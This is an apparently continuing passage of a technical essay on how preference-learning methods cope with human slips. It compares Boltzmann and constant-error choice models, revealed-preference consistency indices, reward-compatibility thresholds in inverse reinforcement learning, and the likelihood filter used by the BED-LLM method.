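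| Question with the slip | Constant 10% error rate | Boltzmann rule, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.55 (better flat wins by 1 point) | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| t = 0.25 (better flat wins by 7 points) | 0.78 | 0.21 |

The Boltzmann rule penalizes the close slip less and the blunder more. Its two results are equal because, when a and b always have the same sum, the posterior depends only on how many times the person took the cheaper flat, which is three out of six in both rows. The constant-rate model instead takes into account that the blunder at 0.25 contradicts the person's other answers.

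Under the Boltzmann rule, a larger mistake can nearly eliminate the true weight. Suppose the cheaper flat is 75 points better on rent, the dearer one is 25 points better on commute, and the person clicks on the dearer flat by accident. The cheaper flat is better by 35 points under the true weight, w = 0.6, and by 25 points under the wrong weight, w = 0.5. With β = 1, the click has a likelihood of about e⁻³⁵ under the true weight and e⁻²⁵ under the wrong one, so the odds shift against the true weight by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Each correct answer at t = 0.55 multiplies the odds in its favor by e, so it takes ten to reverse the shift. Since this person also answers wrongly 27% of the time at t = 0.55, the program would need about 22 questions on average. With a constant error rate, both weights give the accidental click a likelihood of 0.1, so their relative odds do not change.

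The Boltzmann rule therefore has no likelihood floor unless something limits the gap between the options. A designer can add one by mixing the two models:

P(choice) = (1 − λ) × Boltzmann probability + λ ÷ 2

With λ = 0.02, no choice has a probability below 0.01, and the accidental click leaves the odds between 0.5 and 0.6 almost unchanged. The mixture also accounts for the two kinds of noise that the review *Noise in Cognition* describes. The λ term covers general lapses, and the Boltzmann term covers uncertainty about close options.

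Wilde and colleagues objected to the Boltzmann rule mainly because it depends on units. If one path takes a minute longer than another and β = 1, the rule predicts that the user will pick the slower path 27% of the time when time is measured in minutes, but almost never when it is measured in seconds. When they compared methods in 2019, they had to adjust β by hand for each scenario until the simulated users were right about 90% of the time. A constant p avoids this problem but ignores how clear each choice was, so they acknowledge that it may make poor use of accurate answers.

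Later work on robot preferences has often kept the Boltzmann rule. For example, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses it but, to speed up the sampling of weights, replaces its probability with a simpler function. This function equals 1 when the person makes the predicted choice and otherwise falls exponentially with the reward gap. It has no floor either, so a large blunder is about as damaging as under the Boltzmann rule.

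### Questions people can answer

How often people slip also depends on which questions the program asks. Volume removal, the rival method in the 2019 experiment, looks for the question whose answer should remove the most probability from the hypotheses. For a choice between two options, its score is

1 − P(first)² − P(second)²

where each P is the program's own prediction of the answer, averaged over all the hypotheses. The score is highest when both are ½. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, pointed out that two identical options achieve this maximum, although the answer reveals nothing. They suggest that the method works in practice because the search for the best question usually stops at some other local optimum. Even then, it often selects pairs that are nearly the same.

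They propose *information gain* instead, which they write as

(the program's uncertainty about the answer) − (the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the hypotheses)

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. Suppose only w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 remain, with equal probability. The options in a pair at t = 0.5 differ by four points under either weight, so a person who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 chooses the better one 98% of the time. Volume removal gives this pair a score of ½, the same score it gives two identical flats. Information gain gives the pair 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 bits and the identical flats 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

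The second term is useful only if the choice model treats some questions as harder than others. Under a constant error rate, the person's uncertainty is the same for every pair that separates the hypotheses, so maximising information gain does not favour easy choices over close ones. The regret method of 2020 avoids close choices by looking for two paths that are each best under one plausible set of weights and much worse under the other's. The simulated users in those tests followed the Boltzmann rule, although the program assumed a constant p of 0.85. In the driving task, their chance of answering correctly averaged 94% for regret questions and 84% for information gain questions. With more features the figures were 96% and 92%, and for the mobile robot both were 99%.

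Bıyık and colleagues also tested their questions on people. Fifteen participants compared simulated movements in a driving task and an object-tossing task, and twelve compared the movements of a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in a random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and at the end they preferred the movement the program had learned with information gain.

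This is good evidence that the questions were easier, but it doesn't show how many errors real people made, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. The researchers counted wrong answers only in simulation, where information gain led to fewer errors, especially early on. They also asked participants to rank the features of a movement beforehand to encourage consistent answers, so people without that preparation might make more errors.

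The 2019 paper also claimed that asking the best question at each step comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. The journal version withdrew this claim. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) explains that information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, a mathematical property that such a guarantee would need.

Another way to reduce errors is to let people say that two options are about equal. In the model that Bıyık and colleagues use, a number δ represents the smallest difference a person can notice, and the probability of choosing A over B becomes

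1 ÷ (1 + exp(δ + reward of B − reward of A))

With δ = 1, the renter at t = 0.55 would choose the better flat 50% of the time, the worse flat 12% of the time and "about equal" otherwise. Without the "about equal" option, the renter would choose the worse flat 27% of the time. The option also consistently reduced wrong answers in the simulations.

### How often people reverse a choice

Repeated choices give a rough estimate of p. Under the same assumptions as before (stable preferences and independent slips), an agreement rate of A implies

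p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2

The table applies this to the lottery choices from *Experience and rationality under risk* and to the comparisons of AI responses from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

| Repeated choices | Agreement | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, nearly indifferent | 70.8% | 0.82 |
| AI responses, all | 68.0% | 0.80 |
| AI responses, one "much better" at first | 73.9% | 0.85 |
| AI responses, one "slightly better" at first | 58.6% | 0.71 |

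These figures suggest a p of about 0.8 for comparisons that people find close or subjective. That matches the team-monitoring paper but is lower than the 0.9 in much of the robot work. The value for AI responses is uncertain because, with only 75 comparisons, sampling error alone allows anything from about 0.7 to 0.9. A participant who first preferred one response and later called the two about the same also seems to count as disagreeing, which would make the estimate of p too low for a forced choice.

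It is also unclear whether p is lower for slight preferences, since the gap between 73.9% and 58.6% could be due to chance in a sample this small. The researchers still considered slight preferences too inconsistent to use, so they trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference, out of 673 with any preference. This probably removes many slips, but it also removes the close comparisons that would locate a person's weights most precisely.

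Researchers cannot calculate a reversal rate from most of the data that developers use to train language models, because the same person rarely judges the same response twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a few exceptions in the PRISM dataset. One annotator scored the same answer 87 once and 54 another time. Because these are ratings rather than choices, they don't translate directly into a value of p. But if the annotator had scored a rival answer 70 both times, the first answer would have won one comparison and lost the other.

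### Setting the error rate too high or too low

When the priors are equal and every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about each answer, the hypothesis with the fewest mismatches is the most probable for any assumed p between ½ and 1. The value of p affects only how confident the program is. This helps to explain why, in the 2019 simulations, overestimating or underestimating the true accuracy (0.7 or 0.85) by 0.1 made very little difference to how fast the program learned. However, each setting had only 20 trials, and with 52 constraints and a true accuracy of 0.7, the program learned so little in 20 questions that a wrong estimate could hardly have made things worse.

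The assumed p matters much more if the program determines when to stop asking questions. Suppose two hypotheses start equally probable, the person's true accuracy is 0.8, and the program repeats a question that separates the hypotheses until it assigns one of them a probability of at least 95%.

| Assumed p | Required lead in answers | Average number of questions | Chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis |
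|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 13.3 | 0.002% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

Setting p too low makes the person answer many unnecessary questions, while setting it too high makes the program stop too early and be far more confident than it should be. With an assumed p of 0.99, it would stop after the renter's six answers, 98% sure of the wrong weight, so a likelihood floor would help the renter no more than hard elimination. When each extra question takes little effort, it is safer to set p too low.

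Wilde and colleagues prove that their program eventually finds the right region with any assumed accuracy above ½, as long as it keeps asking the questions that separate this region from the others. The proof also requires the person's true accuracy to be above ½ on every pair of paths. If someone misjudges a particular pair most of the time, repeating the question makes the program assign more probability to the wrong answer.

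## Judging a mismatch by its cost: purchases and expert demonstrations

A constant error rate and a mismatch budget both treat all wrong answers alike, but some wrong answers leave a person much worse off than others. If the renter with w = 0.6 slips at t = 0.55, they get a flat that is one point worse for them, but if they slip at t = 0.25, the flat is seven points worse. We can instead calculate how much the person would have lost through their choices if a reward hypothesis were true, and discard the hypothesis only if that loss is too large. Economists have long done something similar with purchases, measuring the loss in money. A recent method for learning from demonstrations measures it in units of the reward hypothesis itself, which makes a fair threshold much harder to choose.

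### Two purchases that rule out every utility function

Economists who study *revealed preference* ask whether any utility function could explain what a person bought. Suppose a shopper spends €20 a week on coffee and tea.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Purchase | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €2 | €1 | 8 coffees, 4 teas | €19 |
| Week 2 | €1 | €2 | 6 coffees, 7 teas | €16 |

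In week 1, the shopper could have bought the week 2 basket and had €1 left for more tea. If the shopper always wants more of both goods, they must therefore strictly prefer the week 1 basket. In week 2, they could have bought the week 1 basket and had €4 left, so by the same reasoning they must strictly prefer the week 2 basket. No utility function that rises with both goods can satisfy both conditions, so these two choices eliminate all such functions, including the shopper's own.

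With more purchases, a contradiction can run through a longer chain. Let xᵢ be the bundle of goods the person bought at prices pᵢ, and let pᵢ·xⱼ be the cost of bundle j at those prices. Bundle i is *directly revealed preferred* to bundle j if

pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ

which means that the person could have afforded j when they bought i. Bundle i is *revealed preferred* to j if a chain of such comparisons leads from i to j. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, then requires that

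if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, then pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ

In other words, bundle i must not have been cheaper than bundle j when the person bought j. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains a finite set of purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP.

The test does not show which purchase was the mistake, because removing either one would resolve the contradiction. It also misses some mistakes. If the shopper had mistakenly bought 12 coffees and 4 teas in week 2, which would have cost €28 at the week 1 prices, the two purchases would have satisfied GARP. Some utility functions would then explain both purchases, but the shopper's own would not be among them.

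*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) lists reasons why a person may violate GARP. People may calculate badly or click on the wrong point. They may use simple rules of thumb in complicated situations, or respond to how a choice is presented. Their preferences may also depend on something the researcher doesn't observe, such as a reference point that shifts between choices, in which case the violation may not be a mistake.

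A systematic error that is the same in every choice doesn't necessarily cause a violation. For example, the choices of the renter with the weekly adverts are consistent, because w = 0.5 fits all of them.

### Counting violations and pricing them

Economists have two classic ways to relax the exact test. The *Houtman–Maks index* is the size of the largest subset of a person's choices that satisfies GARP, often given as a share of all the choices. For the shopper, it is one out of two. The index resembles the vote counts in hypothesis space batch cutting, except that it counts the most choices that any single utility function could explain.

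*Afriat's efficiency index* measures how serious the violations are. It replaces the direct comparison with

e × (pᵢ·xᵢ) ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ

where e is a number between 0 and 1. Bundle i now counts as directly preferred to bundle j only if j would have cost at most a share e of what the person spent. As e falls, fewer comparisons remain and contradictions disappear. The index is the highest e at which none is left. A computer can find it by testing GARP at one value of e, then trying a higher or lower one.

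The shopper's index is 0.95. The week 2 purchase would have cost €19 of the €20 budget in week 1, so once e drops just below 0.95, the week 1 purchase no longer counts as preferred to it. The remaining comparison contradicts nothing, and the choices therefore make sense if the shopper wasted a little over 5% of the week 1 budget.

This is the most favourable explanation, and it may be wrong. If the shopper really prefers the week 1 purchase, the mistake came in week 2, when they could have bought something better for €4 less, so they wasted at least 20% of that week's budget. The index gives the smallest waste that any utility function allows, and the waste under the true one may be larger.

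The two indices can rank people differently because a rare but serious mistake mainly lowers the efficiency index, while frequent small mistakes mainly lower the Houtman–Maks index. Suppose one person makes 24 consistent choices and one very bad one, which conflicts with the others until e falls to 0.70. Their efficiency index is 0.70, but their Houtman–Maks index is 24 out of 25. Another person makes 12 pairs of choices that contradict each other slightly, each pair requiring a 2% cut, and one choice that conflicts with nothing. Their efficiency index is 0.98, but their Houtman–Maks index is 13 out of 25.

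Both indices describe a set of choices, but we can also use efficiency to grade a single hypothesis. For each week, we find the least money that would have bought as much utility under the hypothesis as the actual purchase, and divide it by the €20 spent. If utility is the number of coffees multiplied by the number of teas, the week 1 purchase has a utility of 32. Four coffees and eight teas would have given the same utility for €16, so the efficiency is 0.80.

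| Utility function | Week 1 | Week 2 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffees × teas | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Coffees + teas | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The exact test eliminates both functions. A program that requires an efficiency of 0.75 every week would keep the first and discard the second. Doubling the utilities or adding ten to each doesn't change the result, because the loss is measured in money.

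### Consistency among 1,182 Dutch adults

Choi and colleagues used the efficiency index to measure the quality of people's decisions. They recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts, each equally likely to be the one that paid out. The exchange rate varied, so giving up a point in one account could add more or less than a point to the other. At the end, the computer selected one round for payment at €0.25 per point.

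Mathematically, this is the same problem as buying coffee and tea. The computer drew the budget lines at random, with at least one end at 50 points or more and neither above 100. The researchers treated two allocations as identical if they were within one point of each other, because participants could not position the mouse perfectly.

The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove all the contradictions. The index also varied considerably between participants. The researchers' regression of household wealth on the index implies that it had a standard deviation of roughly 0.13 among the people who managed their household's finances.

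In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, had an average score of 0.954, and 60 of them scored above 0.95. The other 33 violated GARP, so the exact test would have eliminated every utility function for at least 35% of the group. The Berkeley participants faced 50 budget lines instead of 25, which gave them more opportunities to contradict themselves, so the difference in consistency between the two groups may be larger than the difference between their averages.

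A threshold would also affect some groups more than others. In the Dutch sample, older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower on average than young ones, and low-income participants 3.3 points lower than high-income ones. A designer who chose a threshold from tests on students would probably reject more of older people's choices.

Choi and colleagues found that people whose index was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, after controlling for income, education and other characteristics. This suggests that a low score reflects a difficulty with decisions that also affects people outside the experiment. The correlation does not show what caused the violations. Repeated choices, like those used to measure the reversal rates discussed earlier, would help distinguish slips from shifting preferences.

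The experiment also illustrates an error that GARP does not detect. A person who puts every point in the first account, whatever the exchange rate, behaves as if only that account had value, so their efficiency index is 1. But the accounts are equally likely to pay out, so this person gives up money with no benefit in return whenever the second account is cheaper.

To detect such behaviour, the researchers added a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Someone who cares only about the possible payments and their probabilities should be indifferent between an allocation and its mirror image. Adding the mirror images lowered the average index from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 29 participants almost always chose the same end of the line, so this habit explains little of the fall. The check works because the researchers knew that the accounts were interchangeable,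 but for ordinary purchases nobody can usually say in advance which options a person should value equally.

### Random choices can pass

A person may pass a consistency test because the test is weak. Suppose a shopper ignores the prices and picks a random point on each of the two budget lines for coffee and tea. Each week's choice has a 1/3 chance of being affordable in the other week. The choices violate GARP only if both are, which has a probability of 1/9, so a random shopper passes the exact test 89% of the time.

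More purchases make the test much harder to pass by luck. The next table shows the random shopper's chance of passing with these two purchases and with 24 purchases, 12 at each week's prices.

| Required efficiency | Two purchases | 24 purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact test) | 89% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 91% | 2.7% |
| 0.80 | 96% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 98% | 33% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.95 weakens the test only slightly, but at 0.70 a third of random shoppers pass even with 24 purchases. A program would then find utility functions that seem to describe people who have shown no preference.

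The result also depends on which budgets the researcher offers. If prices never change, budget lines never cross, and a shopper who spends the full budget cannot violate GARP. Choi and colleagues consider their test powerful because participants made enough decisions on sufficiently varied budget lines. To judge a threshold in another setting, a researcher can simulate random choices on the budgets used there and see how often they pass, since a high score is informative only if random choices rarely achieve it.

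### From a feasible set to a scale of compatibility

Purchases are single choices, but demonstrations may involve many steps, and theorists of inverse reinforcement learning have their own version of the exact test. A *feasible set* contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. If J\*(r) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn under the reward hypothesis r, and J^E(r) is what the demonstrator's policy earns, the condition is

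J^E(r) = J\*(r)

The feasible set divides rewards into two classes, so a reward under which the demonstrator performs slightly below the optimum fails, just like one under which they perform terribly. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, proposed a graded alternative. They define the *non-compatibility* of a reward as

C(r) = J\*(r) − J^E(r)

and accept the reward if C(r) is no larger than a threshold Δ. With Δ = 0, this is the feasible set again.

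In their example, a person chooses between a muffin, a cake and a vegetable soup. The person's true reward is 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup, so they always eat the muffin. An almost-right hypothesis assigns the three foods rewards of 0.99, 1 and −1, and a badly wrong one assigns −1, −1 and 1. Both fail the hard test because neither makes the muffin the best choice, but the almost-right hypothesis scores 0.01 and the badly wrong one scores 2.

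The original example does not include slips. The table adds two cases in which the person takes the wrong food 5% of the time.

| Reward hypothesis | Always the muffin | Cake 5% of the time | Soup 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| Almost right | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.11 |
| Badly wrong | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |

Either kind of slip removes the true reward from the feasible set. A threshold of 0.1 keeps the true reward in both cases and still eliminates the badly wrong hypothesis. If slips are independent, the expected score of the true reward is the slip rate multiplied by the average loss per slip, which doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations. A sufficiently high threshold therefore keeps the true reward for as long as the program runs, but it also keeps a wrong reward with a similar score. At Δ = 0.11, a program would keep the almost-right hypothesis however many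 breakfasts it observed.

### Why one deviation matters less

Lazzati and colleagues introduced the graded score mainly because the feasible set is hard to learn from a limited number of observations. To prove this, they use a simple family of problems in which a person faces one of S equally likely situations and chooses between two actions. Every reward hypothesis gives the first action a value θ between −1 and 1, the same in all situations, and gives the second action zero.

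If the person always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If they take the second action in just one situation, only θ = 0 is feasible, because a positive θ makes that choice wrong and a negative θ makes all the others wrong. A learner that has seen only the first action can't determine which set is correct until it has observed every situation. With S situations, it therefore needs at least S observations of the person's policy to learn the feasible set in the worst case, which is impractical when S is enormous.

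The proof assumes that the person acts optimally. In the same construction with S = 1,000, a single deviation from optimal action eliminates every reward except the one that gives both actions the same value, but it barely changes the graded score. A θ of 1 then has a non-compatibility of 0.001, and a θ of −1 has 0.999. Failing to observe a deviation also changes the score by at most about 0.001, so a learner can estimate the score from a sample.

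Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment and then estimates the two parts of the score separately. It averages the rewards along the demonstrated trajectories to estimate J^E(r), and uses its exploration data to calculate how well the best policy would do under r. It tests one reward at a time, so it never has to list the feasible set, which is usually infinite.

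The table shows how the required data grow when every bounded reward's score must be accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and d the number of features.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, with no further structure | H³SA × log(1/δ) ÷ ε² | H³SA × (S + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε² |
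| Linear in d known features | H³d × log(1/δ) ÷ ε² | H⁵d × (d + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε² |

In the second row, the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are linear in the features, and the bounds no longer depend on the number of states. The researchers also proved that, for finite environments, no algorithm can explore substantially less in the worst case.

A program with a shorter list of hypotheses needs fewer demonstrations, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose each demonstration is a single choice, rewards lie between −1 and 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof uses, then gives about 5,300 demonstrations for nine hypotheses and 14,600 for a million. These numbers are worst-case guarantees, and a real program may need fewer. But reliably separating the true breakfast reward from the almost-right one would require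 an ε below 0.005, which would multiply the numbers by at least 400.

Because scores are estimated, the program can eliminate a reward whose true score is below the threshold Δ. The designer can reduce this risk by adding ε to the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program then keeps every reward with a true score up to Δ and none with a true score above Δ + 2ε. This margin covers only estimation errors, so the designer still has to choose a Δ large enough to allow for the person's own mistakes. Lazzati and colleagues left empirical tests out of their 2024 paper, so its results do not show what Δ would suit real people.

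### Demonstrators who choose imperfectly

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the method to demonstrators whose shortfall is roughly known, with a loss under the true reward between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. The score becomes the distance between the loss under r and this range, so any loss within the range scores zero. The upper limits on the data needed are the same as for an optimal demonstrator, whatever L and U are.

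If L is zero, U works like an extra tolerance. A positive L also requires that the person not perform too well. Suppose a researcher assumes a loss between 0.05 and 0.15. The person who takes the soup by mistake 5% of the time loses 0.10 under the true reward, which is within that range, so the true reward scores zero. But if the person stops making mistakes, the score rises to 0.05, and the program would eliminate the true reward if the threshold were below 0.05.

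When the researcher is unsure about the bounds L and U, the 2025 paper recommends a larger threshold. This keeps the true reward from being eliminated only if the researcher has some idea how far off the bounds could be.

The same paper considers programs that learn from existing data and can't explore. For these programs, J\*(r) may depend on actions that nobody in the data took. Suppose a robot always turns left, and a hypothesis gives a large reward for a place that may or may not lie to the right. The loss could be zero or very large, and more recordings of left turns would not show which. Lazzati and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest losses consistent with the data. To avoid eliminating a correct reward, a program should discard a reward only if its lowest possible loss exceeds the threshold.

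### Rewards that pass because they are small

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but it multiplies the non-compatibility by that number. Suppose we divide the rewards in the badly wrong breakfast hypothesis by 200, so that −1, −1 and 1 become −0.005, −0.005 and 0.005. The hypothesis still describes a person who loves soup and dislikes muffins, but its non-compatibility with someone who always eats the muffin falls from 2 to 0.01, the same as for the almost-right hypothesis. A threshold on non-compatibility therefore only makes sense if all the hypotheses use a comparable scale.

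A lower bound on the loss doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the person takes the soup 5% of the time and the researcher assumes a loss between 0.05 and 0.15. A version of the wrong hypothesis with rewards of −0.05, −0.05 and 0.05 gives a loss of 0.095, which is inside the range, so this version scores zero, just like the true reward.

Lazzati and colleagues discuss a ratio as an alternative:

F(r) = J^E(r) ÷ J\*(r)

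Multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. But the ratio requires non-negative rewards, and it changes when we add a constant to all of them. Suppose a hypothesis assigns a reward of 1 to the cake and 0 to the other foods. The ratio is then 0 for a person who always eats the muffin. If we add 9 to every reward, the ratio becomes 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9, although the hypothesis still implies the same preferences. The researchers regard neither measure as perfect, but they prefer the difference because it is more common in reinforcement learning and easier to analyse.

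Another problem is that no threshold can eliminate a constant reward. If every outcome has the same value, every policy is optimal, so the non-compatibility is zero whatever the person does. Lowering the threshold makes this worse, because it keeps the constant reward but eliminates the true reward of anyone who ever makes a mistake. The feasible set has the same problem, since only constant rewards remain feasible for a person who sometimes takes each of the three foods.

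The score is therefore unsuitable for ranking hypotheses, because the constant reward would always tie for first. It works better as a filter on a list that the designer has already restricted to meaningful rewards. Lazzati and colleagues allow for such a list, but they present it as a way to use prior knowledge and save computation.

A designer could also divide the loss by the difference between the best and worst returns that any policy can achieve:

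(J\*(r) − J^E(r)) ÷ (J\*(r) − lowest attainable return under r)

This share does not change if we rescale the rewards or add a constant to them. It is undefined for a constant reward, so the program can exclude that case. For the person who sometimes takes the soup, the share is 0.05 under the true reward and 0.95 under the badly wrong one, at any scale. But a wrong hypothesis can now get a low score if it gives one option a very low reward. If it gives the muffin 0, the cake 1 and the soup −99, a person who always eats the muffin loses only 1% of the range, although the hypothesis is wrong about their favourite food.

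Measuring the loss in a unit defined outside the reward function avoids most of these difficulties. The efficiency index uses money. In the factory model, every weight is a number of seconds that the operator would give up, so a loss in seconds would mean the same thing under every hypothesis. The breakfast example has no such common unit, so the designer has to impose a scale.

### What a low score leaves open

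A low score is also a poor guide to what would happen if a robot acted on the reward. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis that assigns a reward of 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup. Its score is 0.01 for a person who always eats the muffin, the same as the almost-right hypothesis. But a robot that maximised this reward would serve soup every day, which is the worst option under the true reward.

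This happens because the score measures the person's loss under the hypothesis, not how much the person would lose if someone acted on it. Demonstrations of one policy show only that the person values no alternative more highly. *Reward Compatibility* notes that even a reward in the feasible set can have another optimal policy that performs badly under the true reward. To rule out the soup hypothesis, the program needs other evidence, such as the person's choice between soup and cake.

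### Small biases and large blunders

Cost-based thresholds change which human errors are dangerous. In the flat example, a wrong answer loses 20 points times the distance between w and t. The table shows the average loss per question for a person with w = 0.6 who answers one of the six questions wrongly. The last two columns cap the loss from any single choice at two points.

| Wrong answer | Loss under w = 0.5 | Loss under w = 0.6 | Capped loss, w = 0.5 | Capped loss, w = 0.6 |
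|---|---|---|---|---|
| At t = 0.55 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| At t = 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With a threshold of 0.5 points and no cap, the program keeps the true weight after the slip on the close question. After the slip on the easy question, it eliminates all nine weights, because even the lowest loss, that of weight 0.5, exceeds the threshold. A misclick is therefore much more damaging than an error between two similar flats, as it is under the Boltzmann rule. The cap limits the damage as a likelihood floor does, and also makes the true weight the best-scoring one again.

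Cost-based thresholds have a clearer advantage when a systematic error is small. The renter who reads the weekly adverts answers every question between t = 0.5 and t = 0.6 wrongly, which is enough for batch cutting to eliminate the true weight, w = 0.6. But none of these answers loses the renter more than two points, because they concern flats of similar value. A threshold of two points per question would therefore keep the true weight whatever mixture of questions the program asked.

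To choose that threshold, the designer must know roughly how much the adverts distort the renter's choices. The program would also keep w = 0.5, which has zero loss on every question, and would still rank it above 0.6.

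## Filtering preference hypotheses written by a language model

The methods so far describe a person's preferences with numbers, such as the weight of rent against commute, and the designer decides in advance what they measure. Many tastes don't fit this format. A viewer may enjoy slow science fiction only when it ends happily, and a designer who never thought of endings would have no number for that. A language model can write hypotheses in ordinary words instead. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson et al., 2025) uses one to propose hypotheses about a user, choose questions, and eliminate any hypothesis that makes even one of the user's answers sufficiently unlikely. The method performed very well in the paper's tests, but language models also played the users.

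### One turn of BED-LLM

A hypothesis θ is a piece of text. In the game of 20 Questions it is the name of, say, an animal, and in a film recommendation task it is a paragraph describing a viewer's tastes. Each turn has four steps:

1. The language model reads the conversation so far and writes a varied list of hypotheses that should fit it.
2. For each hypothesis, the program obtains from the language model the probability of each answer the user gave, supposing that the hypothesis is true. It rejects the hypothesis if any of these probabilities is below 0.2.
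3. The program adds the hypotheses that survived the previous turn, provided they also pass the test on the latest answer.
4. It gives all the survivors equal weight and asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

If fewer than 15 hypotheses survive in 20 Questions, or fewer than five in the film task, the program repeats the first two steps, up to three times in all.

The second step is necessary because language models often ignore part of a conversation. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the target was a man and that people associated him with civil rights or social justice. It then proposed 15 names, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The filter removed those two and kept the other 13.

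Choudhury and colleagues present the filter as a compromise. A full Bayesian update over free text would need too many calls to the language model to be practical. Simply leaving the answers in the model's context takes little computation, but the model then fails to use much of the information in them.

### What the threshold ignores

If yᵢ is the user's answer to question xᵢ, the program keeps θ only if

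P(yᵢ | θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0.2 for every question i so far

The table compares this rule with Bayes' rule for three hypotheses that start out equally probable.

| Likelihoods of ten answers | Weight after filtering | Weight under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 nine times, 0.1 once | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 every time | 0.5 | 0.000002 |

The filter eliminates the second hypothesis, which explains nine answers well. It keeps the third, which explains none of them well, and gives it as much weight as the first.

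Weighting the hypotheses by their likelihoods would need few extra calls, since the program already computes those likelihoods. But Choudhury and colleagues chose not to base the weights on the model's internal probabilities. They had some reason to distrust these probabilities, because when they drew 200 names independently after two questions about a famous person, most of the draws fell on a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. A simple product of likelihoods would also count the answers twice, because the language model already uses them to write its list.

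A lower threshold would protect the true hypothesis from mildly surprising answers but would also keep more wrong hypotheses. It would do little to protect the true hypothesis from a clear mistake. Suppose a user who is thinking of a koala accidentally answers no to "Is it a mammal?" The language model might give that answer a probability of 0.001 for a koala, which is below a threshold of 0.01 as well as one of 0.2.

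A likelihood floor doesn't work well with this filter either. A floor of 0.05 would still leave the koala below the threshold, and with a floor of 0.2 or more, no hypothesis would ever fail.

The same threshold is also much stricter when a question has more possible answers. Suppose the true hypothesis gives the two answers to a yes-or-no question probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and either answer passes. If a question instead has five options, the true hypothesis might give one a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. A user who answers according to those probabilities picks an unlikely option 40% of the time, which eliminates the true hypothesis. It survives five such questions with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, even though the user has made no mistakes and the language model has predicted their behaviour perfectly.

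Choudhury and colleagues give the value of 0.2 in an appendix and use it for both kinds of question. They report no experiments with other values, so it is unclear how much their results depend on it.

### Longer conversations make the test stricter

Suppose a viewer answers honestly, and each answer has a 0.97 chance of clearing the threshold under their true profile. An honest answer can still miss the threshold. For example, someone who generally dislikes horror may name a horror film as the one they remember best. If the answers are independent, the filter keeps the true profile after n answers with probability 0.97ⁿ, which is about 0.54 for 20 answers.

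The threshold never moves, but every question adds another chance to fail, and one failure is enough. A mismatch budget, here a number of answers that may fall below the threshold, would slow the decline:

| Answers | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

As in batch cutting, the budget would also protect nearly correct hypotheses. With two failures allowed, a hypothesis that clears the threshold nine times in ten would have a 68% chance of surviving 20 questions, compared with 12% if the program allowed none.

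These figures don't apply to systematic errors, because such errors occur together. A user who thinks koalas are bears may also give wrong answers about claws, diet and hibernation, and each wrong answer uses up more of the budget.

### Rejected hypotheses can return, but fail again

Choudhury and colleagues call the third step of each turn *hypothesis retention*. The program carries a hypothesis forward only while it keeps passing. This prevents a good hypothesis from being lost because the language model leaves it out the second time it writes a list. The step differs from a retention floor, which would guarantee each hypothesis a minimum weight.

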